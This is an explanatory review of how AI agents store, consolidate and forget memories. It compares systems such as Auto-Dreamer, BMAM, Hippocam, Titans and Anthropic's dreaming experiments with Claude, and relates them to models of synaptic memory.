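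Suppose the grid has two rows, $r_1$ and $r_2$. Monday's failure has the address (1, 0), so it uses only the first row, and Thursday's has the address (0.6, 0.8), so it uses both. The contents to store are the vectors (1, 0) for Monday and (0, 1) for Thursday. The rows must therefore satisfy

$$r_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad 0.6\,r_1 + 0.8\,r_2 = (0,\,1)$$

The solution is $r_2 = (-0.75,\,1.25)$. Reading with Thursday's address gives 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.75, 1.25) = (0, 1), exactly what the system stored, even though the two memories share a row. Writing takes one calculation instead of the many small steps that training would take. When the grid must hold more memories than it has rows, there is usually no exact solution, so the software finds the closest fit and recall becomes less precise.

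Das and colleagues tested Larimar mainly on fact editing, which means replacing a fact that a model has learned with another. Larimar was about as accurate as most competing methods, several of which change the model's weights, and several times faster. It also recalled more facts from long texts than ordinary language models did. Fast writing is a memory function, but Pink and colleagues point out that the tests did not cover learning entirely new facts from one exposure. Edited facts also aren't tied to a time or place, so success at fact editing is weak evidence of memory for events.

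### Records ordered in time

Two newer systems store the time of each event explicitly. *ARTEM* (Tan, Subagdja and Tan, 2026) saves every event under four headings: time, place, the people or things involved, and content. A search returns only events that match closely enough under every heading the question mentions. If none do, the system can report that it has no such memory. For questions about order, it sorts the matching events by date.

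The test compared the new system with vector search on a synthetic book of 200 chapters. Scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect how complete and correct the answers are. When at least one event matched the question, vector search scored between 0.55 and 0.62 with four language models, and the new system did about as well. When no event matched, vector search scored between 0.63 and 0.91, and the new system scored 0.95.

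The largest difference was in putting events in order. The store scored 0.64 alone and 0.59 in the full system, where a language model extracted the events and wrote the answers. Gemini 2 Pro, the best of the models given the whole book in their context window, scored 0.29. On simple recall, Gemini 2 Pro and the full system both scored 0.71. The gain in ordering is specific to episodic memory because it depends on knowing when each event happened. But sorting by date requires no theory of the brain, and the test favours the system because its questions use the same four headings as the store. These results all come from one invented book, and today's models are much stronger than those tested.

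Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BMAM*, built a larger system whose parts carry the names of brain regions. The part called the hippocampus stores episodes and keeps a timeline for each person or thing. Other parts hold general facts, mark important events and direct the search. To find an episode, the system ranks the candidates in four ways: by shared words, by vector similarity, by links in a graph, and by the timeline. It then combines the rankings:

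$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_s \frac{w_s}{60 + \text{rank}_s(d)}$$

Here $\text{rank}_s(d)$ is the position of entry $d$ in ranking $s$, and $w_s$ is the weight of that ranking. Suppose there are only two rankings, vector similarity and the timeline, each with a weight of 1. If Monday's log is 10th by similarity and 1st on the timeline, it scores 1/70 + 1/61 = 0.031. If the old note about the slow network is 1st by similarity and 30th on the timeline, it scores 1/61 + 1/90 = 0.028. The log therefore ranks above the note, although vector search alone would have put the note first.

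BMAM answered 78.45% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, which tests recall from long conversations, not whether an agent gets better at tasks. MemOS, the strongest of the seven systems in the comparison, scored 73.90% with the same language model. The real gap may be smaller, because the MemOS score leaves out trick questions about things the conversation doesn't contain, and BMAM did better on these than its average in a smaller test. MemOS scored higher on LongMemEval, another test of long conversations, with 77.8% to BMAM's 67.6%.

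BMAM was weakest on questions about time, where a timeline should help. On LoCoMo's questions of this kind, it scored 62.3%, while MemOS scored 71.3% and a system called Memobase scored 81.2%. Li and colleagues later narrowed the rules for when to use time-based reasoning and reported a rise from 76.9% to 84.6% on one conversation. That conversation has only 13 questions about time, so the rise is one more correct answer. On LongMemEval, the same change lowered the score on questions about time from 59.4% to 54.9%.

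To find out which parts of BMAM mattered, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time or in pairs and tested the system on 199 LoCoMo questions. Removing the hippocampus part lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 52.8%. That removed the stored episodes as well as the timeline, so the result doesn't show how much the timeline contributes. Removing the same part together with one of two others lowered accuracy only to 74.4% or 73.4%. It is hard to see why removing more would do less harm, and the researchers don't explain it. BMAM's overall lead on LoCoMo may come from combining several kinds of search, from its timeline or from something else.

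### Details that become useful later

Rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty ignore the food and water they pass while exploring a maze. When experimenters return them to the maze hungry or thirsty, they run straight to the food or water they need. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats learned something they had no use for at the time. Damage to the hippocampus impairs latent learning in some experiments but not in others.

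Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that training a network's weights mostly fails to produce this kind of learning. One of their examples is the reversal curse. A language model trained on sentences of the form "X is Y's son" often fails to conclude that Y is X's parent, but easily does so when the sentence is in its context window. Likewise, training on "Plato taught Aristotle" prepares a model to answer whom Plato taught, but may not prepare it to answer who taught Aristotle.

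The researchers therefore gave models an oracle, a perfect search that always supplied the relevant earlier experience, during both training and testing. Models with the oracle did better on many tests that required using an experience for a new purpose, from reversing relations to finding new goals in a maze. The advantage was selective, since trained weights did well on tests of what the training had taught explicitly. Models also had to learn how to use what the oracle retrieved. It helped when individual training examples contained information that the model could use later in the same example.

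An oracle shows how much a complete record helps when the search never fails, but real searches do fail. The gain in these experiments comes from being able to reread the original experience. Lampinen and colleagues, including McClelland, acknowledge that, at some level, this only restates that retrieval is useful. But it gives a reason for keeping whole episodes that is missing from the original CLS theory, where the fast learner mainly protects the slow one from interference. Developers could instead add training examples that spell out the implications of each experience, but they would have to guess in advance which implications will matter.

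Suppose Monday's log also records that the test run took 40 minutes, which was unrelated to the lock. If the team asks a month later why deployments have become slow, an agent that kept the log can still look up the test time, provided its search finds the entry.

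## How can an agent turn stored experiences into general notes between tasks?

Between tasks, a language model can reread an agent's logs, compare several sessions and write notes on what they have in common. In later sessions, the agent reads these notes instead of the logs. This consolidation changes the external store but not the agent's weights. The hard part is deciding what to omit, because a note general enough to help in many sessions leaves out details that a few of them will need.

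### From reflection to sleep-time compute

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien and colleagues built an early system that turned stored experiences into general notes. A language model played 25 characters in a simulated town. The software logged what each character saw and did, and the model rated the importance of every entry from 1 to 10. When the ratings of recent entries added up to more than 150, the character "reflected", which happened two or three times per simulated day. The model generated questions that the 100 latest entries might answer, searched the log for relevant material and wrote conclusions, citing the entries that supported them. For example, entries about a student reading and taking notes on gentrification led to the conclusion that he was dedicated to his research. The conclusions went into the same log, so later reflections could build on them. But reflection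 only added entries, so mistaken conclusions stayed in the log.

*Sleep-time Compute* (2025), by Lin, Snell and colleagues at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, moved such work into the idle time between requests. The model processes material it already has, such as a program's source code, before anyone asks about it, and saves what it infers. On mathematical problems, this preparation let the model reach the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computation after a question arrived. The preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the material.

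In LightMem, a system by Fang, Deng and colleagues (2025), an agent writes notes during tasks and periodically reviews them, following fixed instructions on whether to add, change or delete each entry.

### How Auto-Dreamer rewrites a store

In a system like LightMem, an old note stays unless the model decides to change or delete it, so duplicates and outdated notes tend to pile up. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead removes old notes unless the model writes their content again. It borrows CLS theory's pairing of a fast learner with a slow one as a design principle, not as a claim about how language models work.

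The fast part is a writer, a language model that reads the log of each finished session and adds a few notes to the store. Each note records either a fact about the environment or a procedure, and has a short name and a link to its source log. The writer doesn't read existing notes, so it runs quickly and uses little compute, but it can add notes that repeat or contradict earlier ones.

The slow part is the consolidator, a second language model that runs every eight or ten sessions in the main experiments on text-based tasks. It doesn't work on the whole store at once. The software selects a region, consisting of all notes written since the last consolidation and all older notes that the agent retrieved in that time. Those older notes are included because they are the ones currently affecting the agent's behaviour. The consolidator has a limited number of steps in which to search the store,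 open notes and follow their links back to the original logs. It then writes a new set of notes, and the software swaps this set for the entire region:

$$B_{\text{new}} = (B \setminus R) \cup S$$

Here $B$ is the store, $R$ is the region and $S$ is the new set. Ye and colleagues call this update region rewriting. Notes outside the region stay unchanged until the agent retrieves them again. A new note most often draws on five old ones, so the consolidator combines notes rather than just copying them.

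Suppose the software team gives its coding agent such a system. After the third failed deployment, the region contains four notes:

1. A test run left the test database locked. Releasing the lock fixed the deployment.
2. A colleague's script left the test database locked. Releasing the lock fixed the deployment.
3. The test database was locked again. Releasing the lock fixed the deployment.
4. A slow network can make deployments time out.

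The fourth note is much older. It is in the region because the agent retrieved it on Thursday, when the error message mentioned a timeout. The consolidator opens Thursday's log and finds that the network was working normally. It might then write two notes to replace the four:

- A locked test database can make deployments fail with different error messages, including timeouts.
- When a deployment fails, check for a lock on the test database and release it. If there is no lock, check the network.

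The consolidator has fixed a retrieval problem by changing the text instead of the search. The first of these notes contains the word that Monday's note lacked, so a vector search will probably find it the next time a deployment times out.

The new notes no longer mention the colleague's script. Its log still exists, but in Auto-Dreamer only the consolidator, not the agent, can open the logs.

Region rewriting also lets the consolidator correct its own rules. Suppose that releasing a lock corrupts the data because a backup was still running. The agent had retrieved the rule about releasing locks in that session, so the rule and the new failure end up in the same region, and the consolidator can add the exception to the rule. If the region contained only new notes, the store would end up with a rule and a warning that contradicts it, and the agent might retrieve only one of them.

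### Hiding notes to find out which ones matter

Ye and colleagues train the consolidator by trial and error, with no examples of ideal notes. The consolidator rewrites the same region several times, and each version gets a score. The training algorithm then adjusts the consolidator's weights to make the versions that scored above the group's average more likely. The agent's own weights never change. Only the consolidator learns this way, and it stops learning before deployment.

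The score of a version $S$ is

$$r = U(S) + \alpha\,\bigl(U(S) - \overline{U}_{\text{masked}}(S)\bigr)$$

$U(S)$ is how well the agent performs on a set of test tasks when its store contains only the notes in $S$. The software then hides a fixed share of the notes at random and tests the agent again. $\overline{U}_{\text{masked}}(S)$ is the average result over several such tests, and $\alpha$ sets how much the difference between $U(S)$ and this average counts.

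For example, a version might have two notes, one about locks and one about database migrations. The agent completes 80% of the test tasks with both notes, 50% without the note about locks and 60% without the one about migrations. Hiding half of the notes means hiding one of them, so the masked average is 55%, which is 25 points lower than the result with both notes. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the score is 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.925.

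Another version contains each note twice. The agent again completes 80% of the tasks, but hiding two of the four notes now usually does no harm, because four of the six possible pairs leave a copy of each note. Of the other two pairs, one removes both notes about locks and one removes both notes about migrations. The average with half of the notes hidden is (4 × 80 + 50 + 60) / 6, or about 72%, so the difference is only about 8 points and the score is 0.84. The shorter version scores higher, although the agent did equally well with both. If a note is harmful, hiding it improves the agent's results, which lowers the score further.

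When Ye and colleagues trained a consolidator without the masking term, the agent performed about as well, but the store grew rapidly during training.

### Auto-Dreamer's results

The tests cover household tasks (ALFWorld) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld) in text-based worlds, and tasks on shopping and software sites (WebArena). The store starts empty and grows as the agent works through the tasks. The competing methods include Agent Workflow Memory, which saves reusable procedures, and UMEM, which uses a model trained to write and manage notes during tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the final size of the store in tokens.

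| Method | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.7 | 30.8 | 44.6 |
| LightMem | 28.1 (272,074) | 31.2 (130,001) | 52.0 (370,874) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 30.2 (3,877) | 32.8 (16,846) | 52.0 (890) |
| UMEM | 34.1 (80,918) | 58.4 (62,947) | Not tested |
| Auto-Dreamer, untrained | 31.4 (5,700) | 59.2 (6,900) | 46.6 (1,067) |
| Auto-Dreamer | 41.1 (6,947) | 60.2 (10,954) | 52.3 (927) |

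Auto-Dreamer scored highest on all three benchmarks, but its lead was large only on ScienceWorld, the only one its consolidator had trained on. It led by 1.8 and 0.3 points on the other two. The ALFWorld comparison is somewhat unfair to Auto-Dreamer because UMEM had trained on ALFWorld. On WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory did almost as well with a slightly smaller store.

The untrained version uses the same procedure with an ordinary language model as the consolidator. Its stores are 6 to 11 times smaller than those the writer produces alone, so region rewriting keeps a store compact even without training. Training mainly improves the notes' content. It added about 10 points on ScienceWorld and 6 on WebArena, but only 1 on ALFWorld, where the untrained version already beat UMEM.

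Ye and colleagues also gave each method the same finished store and let those with a consolidation step rewrite it once. Auto-Dreamer again scored highest, but its lead over the next-best method on ScienceWorld shrank from 7 points to 2.3. On ALFWorld it led by 2.6 points. The next-best methods in this test, ExpeL and Mem0, had scored little or no better than using no memory when the store was growing. They may produce decent notes that the agent fails to find among thousands of others.

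How often the consolidator runs also affects performance. On ScienceWorld, consolidating every ten sessions worked better than consolidating after each one, presumably because a single session gives the consolidator too little to compare. It also worked better than consolidating every 20 sessions, because by then the region was too large for the consolidator to work through. The interval made less difference on ALFWorld.

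Two cases from ScienceWorld show what the consolidator can improve. In one, the agent had to put a living thing in the red box in the kitchen. It failed when using the writer's notes, which were about a blue box in the living room and a green box in the bathroom. It succeeded with the consolidated note, which mentioned a "designated container" and listed places where living things are usually found. In the other case, the agent had to find the animals with the longest and shortest lifespans. The writer had recorded the crocodile as the longest-lived animal in one note and the sea turtle in another. A third note contained a faulty instruction, which the agent tried to follow 16 times. The consolidator replaced these notes with advice to compare the available animals.

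### When generalising loses the location

The gain on ALFWorld was small partly because training made the agent worse at one kind of task, examining an object under a lamp. In one such task, the alarm clock was on desk 2 and the lamp on desk 1. The untrained consolidator had kept notes about where things were, and the agent succeeded. The trained consolidator had replaced them with general notes such as "Step-by-step process for examining an object", and the agent kept searching the wrong desk. On the other kinds of task, training improved the ALFWorld result by 4.9 points, from 60.9% to 65.8%.

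Sun and colleagues' model of the brain would leave a detail like the position of a lamp in the hippocampus, because it doesn't predict where lamps are in other rooms. The learner in their model can still consult the hippocampus afterwards, whereas Auto-Dreamer keeps the logs but doesn't let the agent search them. An agent that could search both its general notes and its logs might avoid this failure, though its searches would take longer.

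### How Claude's own notes changed

Anthropic offers its customers a similar process called dreaming. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it launched in May 2026 as a scheduled review in which agents go over earlier sessions and their memory stores and extract patterns from them. Two experiments in Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), published in November, concern the notes that Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes while it works. These notes are part of the material that dreaming reviews.

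One of them used Continual Learning Bench, a different test from Dou and colleagues' CL-bench. Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, it sees the correct one and can write a note. Every question starts a new session, and only the notes carry over. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) describes how differently older and newer models used the notes. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why its answers were wrong. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to record a failure, form a hypothesis, test it, and write down the resulting rule along with how it had verified it.

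According to a Korean summary of the study, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박, 2026), notes raised the average score of Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838 and that of Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833. Opus 5 scored lower without notes, at 0.564, but reached almost the same level with them.

Anthropic also varied the instructions. Telling Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures removed most of the benefit of having notes. Sonnet 4.6 often didn't open its notes, and telling it to read them first and to test its hypotheses almost doubled its score. Sonnet 5 read its notes first nine times out of ten without being told.

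In the other experiment, Claude played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one of the badges that mark progress. Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) reports note lengths of about 978,000 characters for Sonnet 3.7 and 43,400 for Fable 5.

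Sonnet 3.7 created a file for every battle, item and character it met, and most of these files soon went out of date. At one point it began a fourth "master" folder and spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine, without moving in the game. Fable 5 recorded only what it would not see on the screen again, such as plans, routes and rules it had tested. After failing seven times to catch one of the easiest creatures in the game, it noted that changing the timing of its button presses had solved the problem.

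The two models are several generations apart, so the badges can't be credited to the notes. Fable 5 would probably have played better with any notes, or with none. Separating the effect of the notes from that of the model would require giving both sets of notes to the same model. The experiment is stronger evidence that newer models are better at choosing what to write down.

### Dreaming corrects a map

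A wrong note can do lasting damage because the agent relies on it in later sessions. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which an agent that only ever added notes scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. When Claude dreams, it compares its notes with the transcripts of past sessions, so it can catch errors that it didn't notice at the time.

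The study's main example comes from Pokémon. To get to Cerulean City, a player must cross Mt. Moon from west to east. A player who drops off a one-way ledge near the western entrance lands back on an earlier route. Claude used a building near this entrance as a landmark, but its notes wrongly placed the building on the eastern side. When it left the building, it assumed it had already crossed the mountain, walked away from it and fell off the ledge. While it had this note, Claude fell three times, retreated to an earlier town and never reached Cerulean City.

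Anthropic's researchers ran dreaming on the folder with the wrong note. Claude found the contradiction in the transcripts and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, Claude walked straight back to the mountain and then reached the city. The researchers already knew this folder contained an error, so the example doesn't show how many errors dreaming finds when nobody knows where they are, or how often it adds new ones.

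The correction was possible only because the transcripts still existed.

### A wiki written offline

Dreaming can also build something larger than a set of notes. In another experiment, Opus 5 wrote a wiki about the internal documents of Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. The roughly 350,000 files contained about 420 million tokens, far too many for any context window. Over 128 sessions, copies of Claude explored the files, wrote pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the originals. The researchers then asked 25 questions about the documents and graded the answers against a list of criteria.

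| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search in the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki | 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki was a slightly worse source than plain search, and it was most useful as a guide to where to search. With both, Claude scored 8 points higher than with search alone and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. Eight points is about two of the 25 questions, so a different set of questions could easily give a larger or smaller gain.

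Writing the wiki also uses tokens. If it saves 20,000 tokens per question, it takes 50 questions to recover each million tokens used to write it. If each of the 128 sessions had used a million tokens, it would take 6,400 questions to recover them all, leaving aside the benefit of better answers. A large company might ask that many, but a small team with a few hundred questions a year would use fewer tokens by just searching.

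Tests with legal documents suggest that a wiki is more useful when questions require information from several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which were of this kind, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. The wiki made no clear difference on a task where a single document contained most of the required facts. On another task, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 203-kilobyte wiki without summarising them.

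The instructions for writing the wiki can matter a lot. For a simulated takeover, Claude had to describe the terms of a set of contracts. Several copies of Claude had written to one shared table and overwritten one another's entries, and the resulting brief covered only 41 of 57 required facts, or 72%. Claude then analysed the failures, revised the instructions and rebuilt the wiki so that each contract had its own page, written by a single copy of Claude, with the terms quoted word for word. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that coverage rose to 100%. But Claude revised the instructions in response to failures on this task, so they may help less with other contracts. The improvement also came from generalising less, since exact quotations replaced the summary.

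Dreaming can also move notes to where the agent will see them. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, puts the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file into the context window at the start of every session, so the agent doesn't have to search for those notes or even know they exist. But every line takes up space in every session, and a wrong line misleads the agent each time. During dreaming, Claude therefore keeps this file short by moving details into other files and linking to them.

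### Use and disuse in Hippocam

Auto-Dreamer learned from rewards what to keep, and Anthropic mostly leaves the choice to Claude's judgement. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, a system in which what is kept depends on what the agent later uses. Hippocam's memory is the history of its own work, which it keeps compressing, and it has no separate store of notes.

The system divides work into intents, each with a purpose and a condition for ending it. An intent can contain other intents. The coding agent might start with the intent to release a new version, open a second one inside it to find out why the deployment failed, and open a third to inspect the database. When an intent ends, a helper model replaces the intent's messages with one short message containing the outcome, the evidence for it and any lessons, including those from failures. The short message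 leaves out steps that produced nothing useful.

As the history grows, another helper compresses the older part, including messages that are already summaries. The helper separates the story of what the agent did from the knowledge it gained, a division that Zeng and colleagues take from Tulving. The software keeps the original messages under each summary, so the history forms a tree. If a summary isn't detailed enough, the agent can open it to see the messages it replaced, and then open any of those that are also summaries.

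If the coding agent uses its rule about the lock every week, the rule keeps appearing in recent messages, and the next compression covers it together with the latest evidence for it. If the agent never uses the rule again, each compression makes it vaguer. No one therefore has to rate the importance of a memory or set a date for forgetting it.

This could be a problem for rare but serious events. A lesson about restoring a lost database might go unused for two years and shrink to a few words before the agent needs it. The details would still be in the tree, but the agent would have to realise from those few words that it should open them. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the brain replays important events more often, and Hippocam has no equivalent.

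Hippocam also consolidates as it works rather than waiting for a pause between tasks. The table compares it with other systems, all using the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A-Mem maintains a network of linked notes, ACE revises a playbook after feedback, and Letta's agent manages its own memory. StreamBench tests medical diagnosis and the choice of software tools, and the agent receives the correct answer after each attempt. The ScienceWorld figures measure average progress on a task, so they can't be compared with Auto-Dreamer's.

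| Method | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | StreamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 66.9 | 78.4 | 69.0 |
| Letta | 71.2 | 85.1 | 81.3 |
| A-Mem | 87.2 | 95.5 | 79.0 |
| ACE | 91.9 | 97.8 | 75.0 |
| Hippocam | 81.9 | 97.8 | 81.7 |

Hippocam was clearly better than no memory on all three, but ACE and A-Mem beat it on ScienceWorld and Letta came very close on StreamBench. Hippocam stood out more in tests of recall over long interactions. In one that mixes several conversations, it scored 88.7%, and the next best system, Letta, scored 50.4%. ACE scored zero on that test, since a playbook of general advice is little use for remembering what someone mentioned in passing.

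Zeng and colleagues also gave Hippocam its experience of household tasks and then tested it on ScienceWorld, without letting it learn there. It scored 78.9%, close to the 81.9% it reached with experience of ScienceWorld. If the two sets of tasks were equally hard, much of its advantage may come from keeping the context window tidy and general working habits, and less from facts about the environment.

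### What rewriting text cannot change

The most general claim of the memo argument still holds for an agent with consolidated notes, because rewriting notes doesn't change the model. But consolidation weakens the claim about how many entries an agent needs, which was at least 143 in the example with 20 services. If a consolidator worked out the general rule from a few dozen pairs and wrote it down, the agent would need only one note. The consolidator is more likely to find the rule than an agent is during a deployment, because it has time to compare many entries. If it can't find the rule either, rewriting the entries again won't help.

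The agent must also read the notes and act on them. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the model follows long instruction files less reliably than short ones. In the database task, Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, and better notes couldn't have raised its score when it didn't open them. Adding an instruction largely solved that problem, so text can change some of an agent's habits.

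Other abilities are hard to put into text. A note can tell an agent to watch out for ledges, but it doesn't make the agent better at recognising a ledge on the screen. Judging what is worth recording is another such ability. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 had the same database, feedback and empty folder, but only Opus 5 filled the folder with tested rules, because the two models were trained differently.

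## Can a model learn at several speeds at once?

An agent's model could also learn by changing its weights during use, but its learning rate involves a tradeoff. At a high rate, each experience leaves a strong trace that later ones soon overwrite. A low rate protects old knowledge better, but new experiences barely change the weights. CLS theory resolves this with two learners, a fast hippocampus and a slow neocortex. Other researchers spread learning over a range of speeds, either inside each connection or across the parts of a network.

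### Why a single rate forgets so quickly

The idea of learning at several speeds comes from models of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In the memory models of the 1980s, synapses could become stronger or weaker without limit, and the number of memories a network could hold grew in proportion to its size. Around 1990, a group led by the physicist Daniel Amit tried to build such a network on an electronic chip, where every connection has a maximum strength. New memories overwrote old ones so fast that the network could hardly store anything, as Fusi (2017) recounts in *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory*.

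Suppose a synapse can only be weak or strong. Each new memory pushes it one way or the other, and the push takes effect with probability $q$. A memory's trace consists of the synapses that it changed and that later memories have left alone. After $t$ further memories, the strength of the trace is proportional to

$$q\,e^{-qt}$$

The exponential is the share of synapses that no later memory has changed. The factor $q$ in front reflects that a memory that changes few synapses leaves a weak trace from the start. All the other memories produce noise, and the trace becomes unreadable once it is weaker than that noise.

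In *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005) calculated how long a memory would last if a million synapses stored it and a new push arrived every five seconds. With $q = 1$, it lasts about 30 seconds, and a thousand times as many synapses extend this only to about a minute. Lowering $q$ helps up to a point. Memories last longest, about half an hour, at a setting where even a brand-new memory is less than three times as strong as the noise.

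### Synapses that become harder to change

Fusi and colleagues then let the value of $q$ depend on a synapse's history. In their cascade model, a synapse still has only two strengths, but each strength has several levels. At the top level, a push toward the other strength always flips the synapse. At the next level down, it flips the synapse half the time, at the level below that a quarter of the time, and so on. A push toward the strength the synapse already has can move it down a level, where it is harder to flip. When the synapse does flip, it goes to the top level of the other strength.

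Synapses near the top take in new memories easily, and those further down hold on to old ones. In simulations, the memory trace faded roughly as $t^{-3/4}$ instead of exponentially. The researchers estimated that a memory stored in a million synapses would then last about 14 hours, but this leaves out constant factors. The formula they fitted to their simulations gives about 70 minutes for a million synapses with 15 levels, which is still more than a hundred times longer than 30 seconds. The formula also puts the initial trace at 160 times the noise.

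### Linked beakers

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, give each synapse several internal variables and compare them to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength. Strengthening the synapse pours liquid in, and weakening it takes liquid out. Liquid then flows through the tubes until the levels even out. If $u_k$ is the level in beaker $k$, measured from its resting point, it changes according to

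$$C_k\,\frac{du_k}{dt} = g_{k-1}\,(u_{k-1}-u_k) + g_k\,(u_{k+1}-u_k)$$

Here $C_k$ is the size of the beaker and $g_k$ the size of the tube connecting it to the next. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before it and each tube half as large, so each beaker responds about four times more slowly than the one before. Liquid flows both ways through the tubes. An old change spreads along the row, and when later memories disturb the first beaker, the beakers behind it bring its level partway back.

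With these sizes, the trace fades roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$. This is about as slow as a power law can be, because if traces faded more slowly, old changes would pile up and the synapse's strength would grow without limit. A row of identical beakers would make the trace fade just as slowly, but it would need on the order of 100 beakers to cover 10,000 memories. With growing beakers and shrinking tubes, the slowest of $m$ beakers responds over about $2^{2m+1}$ memories, so seven are enough.

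The table shows how strong a memory would be under each of these laws after 10,000 more memories have arrived, which would take about 14 hours at one every five seconds. Strengths are percentages of the strongest trace a new memory can leave, and they ignore constant factors.

| Synapse | Strength when new | After 10,000 further memories |
|---|---|---|
| One rate, $q = 1$ | 100% | Practically 0 |
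| One rate, $q = 0.001$ | 0.1% | 0.000005% |
| One rate, $q = 0.0001$ | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Cascade | 100% | 0.1% |
| Linked variables | 100% | 1% |

With a million synapses, the noise is about 0.1% on this scale, so only the linked variables leave a clearly readable trace. The best single rate for a memory of this age, 0.0001, leaves a trace about 270 times weaker than that of the linked variables. Fusi later described the cascade's decay as roughly $1/t$, which would lower its entry to 0.01%.

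In the linked model, a memory's lifetime grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses, while in the cascade model it grows at best a little faster than the square root of that number. Benna and Fusi estimate that this could increase the capacity of a human brain almost ten-million-fold. But the result requires a good balance between strengthening and weakening. The model also assumes that memories are random and unrelated, so it describes how long a record survives, not how a brain or program would find the rule behind three similar failures.

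### Titans: surprise decides what to write

Titans, an earlier design by some of the researchers behind Nested Learning, gives a language model a memory that changes as the model processes text. The memory is a small neural network. For each token, the model computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content to store under that label. The memory network predicts the value from the key. Titans treats the prediction error as a measure of surprise, and a larger error changes the memory more.

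In the simplest version, the memory is a grid of numbers $M$. Behrouz and colleagues show that learning from the prediction error then gives an update of the form

$$M_t = \alpha\,M_{t-1} - \eta\,(M_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The expression in brackets is the error for key $k_t$ and value $v_t$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much the error changes the memory, and a value of $\alpha$ slightly below 1 makes old content fade. Titans also carries part of each change over to the next tokens, so it writes text that follows a surprise more strongly too.

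Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, the key is always 1, $\eta$ is 0.5, and nothing fades. The coding agent reads a log in which every "test passed" line has the value 1. The memory moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, with each change half the size of the last. Then a database error arrives with the value −1. The prediction is now off by 1.875, and the memory changes by about 0.94, which is 7.5 times as much as for the previous line.

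Surprise is only a rough guide to importance. A random session number is always surprising but almost never useful, and a memory that stores whatever the model failed to predict will fill up with such noise. In the model by Sun and colleagues, such detail should stay out of the slow learner. In Titans, it stays only briefly, because the memory is lost with the context, as in other test-time training.

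### Blocks that update at different intervals

Nested Learning adds slower memories. Behrouz and colleagues replace each of a transformer's frozen feedforward layers with a chain of feedforward blocks that keep learning, each at its own interval. They call this a continuum memory system. A block with an interval of $C$ tokens follows the rule

$$\theta_{i+1} = \begin{cases} \theta_i - \displaystyle\sum_{t=i-C+1}^{i} \eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta_t;\,x_t) & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } C\\[2ex] \theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

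Here $\theta_i$ is the block's weights at token $i$, and $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how the weights must change to reduce that error, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The block's weights stay fixed while the corrections add up, and then all the corrections are applied at once.

Suppose the coding agent's model has blocks that update every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and the agent reads 200,000 tokens of logs and code. The log of Monday's failed deployment is 500 tokens long and ends at token 42,500.

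| Interval | Updates in total | First update that includes the failure | Failure's share of the text behind it | Later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | Token 43,000 | 50% | 157 |
| 10,000 | 20 | Token 50,000 | 5% | 15 |
| 100,000 | 2 | Token 100,000 | 0.5% | 1 |

The fastest block reacts almost at once, but each of its 157 later updates may overwrite what it learned. The slowest block has only one later update, but Monday's failure has little influence on it because it mostly learns what the whole stretch of 100,000 tokens has in common. If locked databases had caused 20 such failures in that stretch, they would make up 10% of the text, and the block would be more likely to learn the rule. A failure gets no extra weight for being serious. If the agent had stopped at token 95,000, the slowest block would have learned nothing from those tokens.

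When a fast block loses some knowledge, a slower one may still store it. Behrouz and colleagues argue that the knowledge can even return to the fast block, in versions where training connects the blocks' starting weights. This link is less direct than the tubes between the beakers, through which each level constantly affects its neighbours. According to Fusi, memories in synapses without such links can also fade as $1/\sqrt{t}$, but only if most of the synapses are slow. New memories then start out much weaker, and their lifetimes grow only with the square root of the number of synapses. Using several speeds without closely linking them may therefore bring only part of the benefit.

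Slow blocks also delay overwriting more than they prevent it. After 2 million tokens, the slowest block in the example has had 20 updates, as many as the middle one had after 200,000. Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting isn't solved, and they regard it as a natural result of compressing more and more experience into a network of limited capacity.

### How Hope performed

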